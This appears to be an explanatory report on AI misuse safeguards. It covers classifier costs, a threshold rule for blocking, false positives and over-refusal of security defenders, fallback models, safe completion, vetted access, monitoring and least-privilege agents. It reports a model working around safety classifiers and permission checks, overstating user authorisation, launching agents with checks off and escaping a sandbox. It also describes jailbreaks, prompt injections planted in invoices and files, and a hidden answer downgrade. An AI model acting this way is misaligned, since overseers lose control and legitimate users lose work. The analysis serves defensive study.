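| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
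|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the older design. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1 percent to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

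Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87 percent from the original system, from 0.38 percent of traffic to 0.05 percent. Much of that drop probably came from better training and calibration, because the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for the 2026 comparison. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the version without a probe.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in that many attempts, but the difference could be due to chance.

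According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the bounty programme found no technique that fully unlocked the version with a small and a large classifier, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it. They needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's results depend on who takes part and how long they spend, so a better-equipped attacker may still succeed when the programme finds nothing.

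### When to block

An accurate classifier gives the developer a good estimate of how likely a request is to be dangerous. The developer still has to choose the probability at which to block a request, and that choice depends on how severe the harm would be.

Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm of answering a dangerous request, and B the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one, with H and B in the same units. If the developer answers, the expected harm is p × H. If it blocks, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B, because blocking costs something only when the request was legitimate. The developer should block when answering would be worse:

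p × H > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (H + B) > B. Dividing by H + B gives the rule:

**block when p > B / (H + B)**

Suppose answering a dangerous request does ten times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, so H = 10B. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9 percent. For a request that might contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, suppose H = 10,000B. With the same classifier and users, the threshold falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent, solely because the harm is more severe. The developer should then block even if 9,999 out of every 10,000 similar requests are harmless.

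The rule also explains why a sensible developer deliberately lets some milder misuse through. With a threshold of 9 percent, requests with a 5 percent chance of being part of a scam get answered. One in twenty of those answers helps a scammer, and the developer accepts this because refusing the other nineteen people would do more harm.

H is much smaller than the damage of an attack, because most people who get a dangerous answer will not carry one out, and some of those who do would have managed without the model. Suppose an attack would do a billion times as much harm as one needless refusal, but a single answer raises the chance of the attack by only one in 100,000. H is then 10,000B. H depends on capability gain, so it is close to zero when the model adds nothing to what is already available. B is lower if a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker fallback model.

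The rule is weak because nobody can measure H well. Two careful analysts could disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much one answer contributes to a biological attack, and their thresholds would differ by about as much. The probabilities are also unreliable when an attacker tries to make a request look innocent.

Anthropic's 2025 method is easier to use because it caps false positives, which avoids the need to estimate H. But a cap still implies a judgement about severity, because a developer that tolerates more false positives for a more capable model is acting as though H has risen.

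### Why most blocks hit legitimate users

Even if the classifier refuses only 0.05 percent of requests, most of the requests it blocks will be legitimate, because dangerous requests are so rare.

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier blocks 0.05 percent of all requests, or 5,000. Even if the classifier catches all 100 dangerous requests, the other 4,900 blocks, 98 percent of the total, hit legitimate users.

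The 4,900 needless refusals do 4,900B of harm in total, and catching 100 dangerous requests prevents 100H, so the classifier does more good than harm if H is more than 49 times B. If the dangerous requests are about nerve agents and H = 10,000B, it prevents about 200 times as much harm as it causes. If they are about petty scams and H = 10B, the same classifier with the same error rate causes nearly five times as much harm as it prevents.

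A system can do more good than harm overall even if its threshold is badly chosen. If all 100 dangerous requests were among the 1,000 that looked most suspicious, the other 4,000 blocks would stop no dangerous requests. The developer should therefore apply the rule to each request, according to its own probability of being dangerous, and not just check the overall result.

The example also shows how little evidence it takes to block a request when the possible harm is severe. On average, one request in 100,000 is dangerous. To reach the 9 percent threshold, a request must have features about 10,000 times as common among dangerous requests as among legitimate ones, while features only about ten times as common are enough to reach the 0.01 percent threshold. Naming a pathogen could easily be enough to reach the lower threshold, even though nearly everyone who does so is a student, a nurse or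 a worried parent.

If H were a million times B, the threshold would fall to 0.0001 percent, which is below the average probability for all requests in the example. The developer would then have to block every request that didn't look clearly safer than average. Most legitimate requests would get through only if the classifier were good enough to give them a very low probability.

False positives also affect some users more than others. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's requests concern chemistry, and all its false positives are among them. An overall false positive rate of 0.05 percent then means that the classifier wrongly blocks about 5 percent of chemistry requests. A chemist who sends 20 of these requests a day would be blocked about once a day. If the developer publishes only the overall rate, these users have little idea how often they will be blocked.

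A block is also poor evidence against the person who triggered it. In the first example, a developer that banned every blocked user would ban up to 49 innocent people for each guilty one. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but a toxicologist will trigger more blocks than most people.

### The safety margin

The threshold for blocking is very low, so most requests just above it will be legitimate. This creates the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks out of caution. Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier.

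The company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It believes the underlying model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a missed request could do more harm than with an earlier model.

The margin is also meant to stop some jailbreaks. A jailbreak might make any request look slightly less suspicious to the classifier. If the threshold lay exactly at the edge of dangerous content, that jailbreak would unlock some of the dangerous content. With a wide margin, it unlocks only harmless material that the classifier had been blocking out of caution. The margin gives much less protection against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look completely ordinary.

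A wider margin also means more false positives, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99 percent of the time, but said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also said that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The classifier therefore prevented little harm, and the blocking rule alone does little to justify the extra false positives. But the US government had restricted the model because of the researchers' finding, and Anthropic needed to resolve the government's concerns.

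#### Making the margin smaller

Anthropic says it can adjust the size of the margin. Raising the threshold is easy and lets more harmless requests through, but it also lets through more dangerous ones. Improving the classifier so that it separates the two more cleanly is slower.

When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block in August 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Blocked requests fell sharply, which suggests that many had been far from the boundary, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic gave a figure for this fall but none for the dangerous requests the new classifier might miss, which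 leaves some doubt about how reliably it blocks them.

Launching with a wide margin and narrowing it later makes sense if the company does narrow it. A needless refusal is annoying, but the user can try again once the margin is narrower, whereas the company can't take back a dangerous answer. This argument gets weaker the longer the wide margin stays in place, because the lost benefits add up and legitimate users may leave for a less careful competitor.

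### Complaints from security researchers

Fable 5's users noticed the margin within a day of its June 2026 launch. Valentina Palmiotti, an IBM researcher, complained that the model would not even read a blog post and rejected anything "tangentially cyber related". According to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the chat paused and users saw a notice that the model's safety measures had flagged their message for cybersecurity or biology topics.

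Other users suspected that the classifier was reacting to vocabulary. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quotes Matt Suiche, a security industry veteran, who thought that any word associated with cybersecurity would trigger the classifier. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately made the filters conservative and that they were stricter than ideal. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also said that they were a little too reactive at launch.

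IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had expected its safeguards to divert fewer than 5 percent of sessions to a weaker model. It also reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered them with standard cancer terminology. If few sessions involve security or biology, the overall rate could be below 5 percent even if specialists in those fields triggered the safeguards in nearly every session.

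These complaints show that the problem existed, but not how common it was. People whose requests went through had no reason to post about it, and none of those who complained reported how many requests they had made.

### The evidence on blocked defenders

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, has measured how often models refuse people defending computer systems. Its study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so every refusal was a false positive.

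The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. The rate was much higher for some of the most important tasks:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and Kale's team studied three models from 2024, which refused requests because of their own training, not a separate classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. These figures don't describe Fable 5 or Constitutional Classifiers, and newer models may do better or worse.

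The study also defines refusal broadly. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2 percent as outright refusals, but the study's figure also includes vague answers that left out the practical details and answers that told the student to consult a professional. The figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged, both because of this broad definition and because nearly all of the study's requests concerned security.

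#### Words that look like an attack

Wording appeared to strongly affect refusals in the study. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of requests without them. Defenders can hardly avoid these words because they have to discuss an attack to stop it.

The models were responding to more than forbidden words, however. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, using a scale on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on suspicious words and claims of permission scored only 0.572, while predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned a broad concept of harmful requests that includes ordinary defensive work.

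This is roughly what we would expect from the blocking rule if the developers had treated cyberattacks as very severe. The study can't show whether the refusals were worthwhile, because its data contain no attackers. A model that refused nothing would have scored perfectly in this contest, but it might also have helped any attackers who used it.

#### Why saying "I'm authorised" doesn't help

Some of the students told the model that they were on the defending team or that the contest was official. The models refused 21.8 percent of these requests, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. Part of the gap could arise because people explain themselves more when they ask for something sensitive. To check this, the researchers removed the explanations and submitted the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the explanations seem to have increased refusals.

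Campbell and colleagues regard this as a failure, because permission is central to real security work. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. Such a claim should lower the estimated probability of danger only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do, and anyone can make it. A model could therefore reasonably ignore the claim. Treating an honest explanation as a reason for suspicion is harder to justify, unless attackers offer such explanations more often than defenders do.

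The researchers also argue that these refusals help attackers, who can use models without safeguards while defenders have to use cautious ones. As with searches for vulnerabilities, the strength of this argument depends on whether attackers could get the same help from a freely available model.

Refusals could do more harm as security teams hand work to autonomous AI agents. A student who is refused can rephrase the request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may be unable to do either, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

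## Responses between a full answer and a refusal

Most people whose requests a classifier flags are legitimate users, so a developer has good reason to offer them something better than a refusal. The developer can pass the request to a weaker model or train the main model to answer in general terms. It can also relax the safeguards for people it has vetted and monitor everyone else for misuse. If the system can also take actions, its operators can limit those actions.

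### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the answer usually comes from a less capable Claude model, called the fallback model. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three triggers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. The fallback model in these cases was Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic said the fallback model answered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

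According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch too.

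If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Companies that build Fable 5 into their own software get no fallback unless they set one up. Anthropic tells them that a refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, and includes the name of the classifier responsible. A program that doesn't check for refusals could therefore treat one as a completed request.

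#### The downgrade that users couldn't see

When users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 originally also gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and that researchers objected within hours. Bai cites Anthropic's estimate that the restriction affected about 0.03 percent of traffic.

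Anthropic gave in the next day and replaced the hidden weakening with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

The critics had a strong case. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer is weaker may rely on it, and can't report that a harmless request was wrongly flagged. Without a notice, outside testers also can't tell which system they are measuring. Attackers can use a visible notice to learn when they have triggered the classifier and to find wording that doesn't. But the notice is probably still worth having for a restriction that affects many legitimate users.

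#### Which requests suit a fallback

The blocking rule from the previous section compared H, the harm of answering a dangerous request, with B, the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. A fallback reduces both sides of the comparison. Suppose the weaker model gives legitimate users 80 percent of the benefit and gives attackers 10 percent of the dangerous help. Using it costs a legitimate user 0.2B and prevents 0.9H of harm. If p is the probability that the request is dangerous, the fallback is better than a full answer when:

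p × 0.9H > (1 − p) × 0.2B

If H = 10,000B, the threshold is about one in 45,000. Refusing outright is better than falling back when the harm the weaker model could still do outweighs the benefit it still gives:

p × 0.1H > (1 − p) × 0.8B

This threshold is about one in 1,250. The main model should therefore answer requests below the first threshold, the weaker model should answer those between the two, and the system should refuse the rest. Without a fallback, the earlier threshold of about one in 10,000 would apply.

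Anthropic's system has roughly this shape, because the Opus models have safeguards of their own and may also refuse.

The calculation depends on the weaker model being much less useful to attackers, but fallback models improve too. Biology requests that Anthropic diverted in June went to Opus 4.8, but they would now go to Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much biological help as Fable 5 can. In cybersecurity, however, Opus 5 is capable enough to need its own fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5's do.

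#### What legitimate users lose

The September 2026 release of Fable 5.1 gives some idea of how much safeguards can lower a model's performance, because Anthropic tested it alongside Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software blogger paddo (2026) compares their results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 55.8 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened, although paddo points out that none of the listed subjects is cybersecurity.

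The gap is a rough estimate. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so random variation could account for some of the difference. Anthropic also says that an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards caused the gap, and the current version may affect users less. The effect was far larger for some kinds of work at Fable 5's launch. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100 percent on the ProgramBench benchmark.

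#### When the weaker model is easier to attack

Falling back to an older model can also make prompt injection attacks more likely to succeed. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them instead of its user's. Newer models tend to resist these attacks better, but a suspicious-looking hidden instruction may trigger the classifier and send the task to an older model.

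Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with its normal safeguards on. According to paddo, one automated attacker caused 64 percent of requests to fall back to another model. Every successful attack was against a fallback model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In another test, 21 of 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model.

These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that succeeded, since the classifiers had sent the most suspicious requests to fallback models. Anthropic found a related weakness in its tests of general conduct, where Fable 5.1 with fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a fallback model that resists attacks well, or by stopping the task when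 the request comes from an automated process.

### Answering without the dangerous details

OpenAI developed a different response, which it calls safe completion. The same model answers but gives only as much detail as it safely can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

A weakness of refusal training is that a model's response can depend on the user's apparent intent, which a user can change by rewording the request. OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that was more openly about setting something off. GPT-5, a later model, declined to give the figures even when the request sounded innocent, but it referred the user to safety standards and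 offered a circuit template without numbers.

#### How OpenAI trains the model

In the first stage of training, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the safety policy for that subject. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer. Another model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining examples, leaving out the policy text so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

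In the second stage, the model writes answers and gets a score for each. One grader gives a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The reward, r, is the product of the two:

**r = h × s**

Here is how four possible answers to a dangerous request might score, with invented numbers:

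| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training pushes the model towards the third answer. But the formula lets helpfulness make up for a small loss of safety. A complete answer with a safety score of 0.7 would score 0.7 overall, more than the fully safe answer. The graders therefore have to lower the safety score sharply as soon as an answer becomes useful for causing harm.

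Under its revised policy on illicit behaviour, OpenAI considers whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not explain how to carry them out. If a user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give other users.

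#### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in safety training. Those in the second, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic, collected four answers to each from every model, and had another AI model grade the answers.

In the first pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, apart from a small decline for malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in every group, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

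Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| First pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The first pair is better evidence for the method because GPT-5's other improvements can't explain the difference. This pair suggests a large gain in helpfulness and at most a small gain in safety.

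The new models' mistakes were also less serious. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. A developer mainly concerned with severe harm may care more about this difference than about the total number of unsafe answers.

Reviewers still judged about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers unsafe. The requests came from ordinary use, so the results provide little evidence about whether someone could get too much detail by repeatedly rewording a question. A patient user might also combine several general answers into something more specific than any of them.

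### Giving vetted users more

A weaker or vaguer answer is little use to a professional who needs the full capability. Vetting users strengthens the case for giving them a full answer. Dangerous requests are rarer among people whose work the developer has checked, and refusing those people does more damage because they have a real need for the answer.

Anthropic began with cybersecurity, giving access to Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Security Point Break's *Anthropic Puts Mythos on a Leash* reports that the programme was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including critical infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

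Anthropic can relax safeguards in one subject and keep them in another. It planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This would limit the damage if Anthropic misjudged someone, since a dishonest biologist wouldn't also get help with hacking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two ways to get the 5.1 models with fewer safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology, and Anthropic expected to add Mythos 5.1 to its Cyber Verification Program soon. paddo reports that the biology programme had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and that only American organisations could join.

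OpenAI's similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives verified defenders more permissive access for approved work. According to Security Point Break, OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June 2026 as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure.

#### What can go wrong with vetting

Even after a developer vets an organisation, an employee may misuse its access or a criminal may steal a login. Fewer classifiers apply to vetted accounts, so that person can get help that the public version would have blocked. The developer can reduce this danger by approving named individuals, requiring strong login security, and watching vetted accounts more closely than ordinary ones.

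The check also has to happen outside the conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. If the company relied on the model to decide who was a genuine security tester, someone might pass as one by lying confidently.

Wrongly denying access leaves defenders without help. A large bank can complete an application and pass a security review more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used software. A rule that admits only American organisations excludes foreign vaccine researchers, however good their credentials.

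Vetting also gives private companies the power to decide who gets important defensive tools. Justin Beals, who runs the compliance company Strike Graph, told Security Point Break that controlled release was right but that the standard should be "verifiable transparency". Developers could partly answer this criticism by publishing their admission criteria, the number of applicants they reject, and a way to appeal. They would still have to keep secret the details of their checks that applicants could use to cheat.

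### Catching people who keep trying

A developer might be able to prevent severe misuse even if its model sometimes answers dangerous requests. If someone needs many answers to carry out a project, as they probably would to build a mass-casualty weapon, the developer has many chances to notice them and close their account.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 50 dangerous requests, and monitoring has a 10 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent, so monitoring would still catch this attacker about 99.5 percent of the time.

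An attacker who needs one answer would escape notice 90 percent of the time, and one who needs five would escape 59 percent of the time. Monitoring therefore works better against long weapons projects than against cyberattacks in which one answer can do serious damage.

The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of getting caught. An attacker who finds wording that the monitor usually misses can keep using it. If that wording reduces the chance of detection to 0.1 percent per request, the attacker gets all 50 answers unnoticed about 95 percent of the time. Using several different monitors helps, because the same wording is less likely to fool all of them.

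The number of attackers matters too. If 100 people independently attempted the project with the original 10 percent chance of detection, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one finished unnoticed. A developer that starts catching serious attempts should therefore tighten its safeguards, even if it has caught everyone it knows about.

#### What monitoring requires

A ban does little if the person can open another account with a new email address. To enforce bans, the developer has to verify who its users are, for instance by checking passports before giving access to the most dangerous capabilities. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

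The developer also needs people who can review suspicious cases quickly. If a service handles 10 million requests a month and sends the most suspicious 0.1 percent to specialists, they have 10,000 cases to review each month. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about ten people. If the queue grows to several weeks, an attacker may finish before anyone reads the first request, so the developer may need to pause the most suspicious accounts until someone reviews them.

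Because innocent specialists trigger classifiers more often than other users, the penalty for repeated triggers should increase gradually. Clifford describes warning users whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks, then temporarily reducing their access, and finally banning them. A developer can also make repeated attempts more expensive by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic does this for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before Fable 5 writes anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates of any it uses. Legitimate users still have to pay when one of these requests is wrongly blocked.

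Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also covers Mythos 5, later models of similar capability, and traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. The company says it logs every time a person looks at the data, doesn't use it to train models, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Even so, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions because of the policy.

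The 30-day limit protects privacy but may also help a patient attacker. Someone who spreads a project over six months could have most of their requests deleted before anyone connects them, unless an earlier one had already attracted attention. Clifford suggests that developers can intrude less on privacy by reporting on broad patterns of misuse without staff reading individual conversations. Such reports can reveal a new kind of attack, but someone still has to look at individual records before banning a person for it.

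### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or running programs. Its operator can limit the damage it does by giving it only the access it needs, without working out whether a request is malicious. Security engineers apply the same principle, called least privilege, to ordinary software.

Suppose a small company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent may read invoices and draft replies and payments, but it may not delete records or pay anyone. The company enforces these limits by giving the agent an email login without permission to delete, and no bank login.

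A criminal sends a company an invoice for $4,800. The file contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay a new bank account and then delete the email. If the agent follows them, it only creates a draft payment. An employee notices the unfamiliar account number and phones the supplier. When the agent tries to delete the email, the mail server rejects the command, so the company still has the email as evidence.

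The limits would work the same way if the agent had misread the account number, if a dishonest employee had asked it to make the payment, or if the attack had fooled every classifier.

| Action | Company's rule | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Allowed in one folder | The agent may copy confidential details into a draft |
| Draft replies and payments | Allowed | An employee may approve a misleading draft |
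| Send a message outside the company | An employee approves it | The employee may miss confidential information |
| Delete a record | Login doesn't permit it | Unwanted records build up until someone removes them |
| Make a payment | An employee makes it from a separate account | The employee may make a mistake |

#### Spending caps, isolation and approval

The company might later let the agent pay small bills to save time. A total limit of $200 a day is better than a limit of $50 per payment, because an agent that made 200 payments of $50 would spend $10,000. If someone checks the account every week, the company can lose at most $1,400 under the daily limit before anyone looks.

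Isolation means running the agent in an environment, often called a sandbox, that separates it from other systems. For example, the invoice agent might be able to open only one folder and contact only the company's mail server. Reading confidential files is much more dangerous if the agent can also send data anywhere on the internet, so the operator should consider permissions in combination as well as individually.

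Human approval works best when the agent asks for it rarely. An employee who has to approve 200 actions a day will probably stop reading them. The company can reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. If deleted emails stayed in a folder for 30 days, the agent could delete emails without approval, and the employee could concentrate on payments and messages that nobody can take back.

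#### Limits the agent can't change

Telling an agent in its prompt not to spend money is a weak safeguard, because the agent may misunderstand the instruction or follow a hidden one instead. Software outside the agent that the agent can't alter should enforce the limit.

Anthropic found evidence for this when it monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, but at that rate a system producing 10 million outputs could have up to 1,000 of them. During external testing, the model also used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic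 rated that incident low in severity.

A company running an agent would do better to keep the bank login off the agent's computer. A permission check can fail, but without a login the agent can't make payments unless it obtains one elsewhere.

#### Who sets the limits

These measures mainly protect the person or company that sets them. Someone who wants to use an agent for a cyberattack will give it every permission it needs and approve every harmful step. The measures also don't block dangerous information, since an agent that can only write drafts can still draft instructions for a weapon. The developer has to set the limits itself to guard against malicious users.

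A developer can sell a restricted tool instead of direct access to its model. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. Anthropic offers it to all its Enterprise customers, although only vetted users can give Mythos 5.1 instructions directly. Customers can use the stronger model for one defensive task but can't simply ask it to write an exploit. A dishonest customer could still scan software that other people rely on and keep the flaws secret.

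## What several layers add to one

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard against severe harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may have to get past the model's refusal training, a classifier, an identity check and the staff who review suspicious accounts. Engineers call this defence in depth. If one safeguard fails, another may still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers need defence in depth because no single technique guarantees enough safety. How much a second layer adds depends on how many harmful requests it catches that the first one misses.

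### Holes that line up

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates defence in depth with slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason's research on accidents. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) describes layers of different kinds, including equipment such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and surgeons, and written procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no damage, but an accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard through.

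Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and violations by the people doing the work. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers or managers built into the system, such as an unreliable alarm, and they can go unnoticed for years. A single cause can open holes in several layers, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another.

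Someone trying to cause harm can look for a way through the layers, try again after each failure, and reuse whatever works. Reason's model needs correcting for this, because *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10 percent of whatever gets past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1 percent.

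The benefit is smaller if the classifiers tend to miss the same requests. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and r the correlation between their misses. The share of dangerous requests that both miss is:

**p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

When both miss rates are 10 percent, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Correlation between misses | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
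|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still catches nearly half of what the first misses, so it may be worth having. But a developer who assumed the layers failed independently would expect 1 percent of dangerous requests to get through, when 5.5 percent actually would.

The correlation between two layers' misses can look modest even when the second layer adds nothing. If one layer misses 10 percent of dangerous requests and the other misses 50 percent, the highest possible correlation is about 0.33. At that value, the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one missed.

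### Why layers miss the same requests

Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably both be weak on anything those examples leave out. Classifiers built from the same base model can also inherit its weaknesses, such as poor performance in a rarely used language. Even safeguards that work differently can share a blind spot if they follow the same flawed rules, which are a latent condition in Reason's sense. If a developer's list of forbidden content omits a type of weapon, and the developer uses that list for refusal training, classifiers and monitoring, all three may miss requests about it.

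Using different mechanisms can reduce the overlap between layers, as Anthropic found when it paired a probe with a separate classifier, even though the two had similar training data.

Safeguards also miss the same attacks because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Almost any safeguard can easily catch a blunt request for a nerve agent recipe, but a skilled attacker's request may fool most of them. Two safeguards can therefore fail together even if they share no data, rules or software.

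### A test of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, measured this overlap directly. They worked mainly with Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusal training, because researchers can study shared failures only if the safeguards sometimes fail. They tested seven:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model rates as very improbable;
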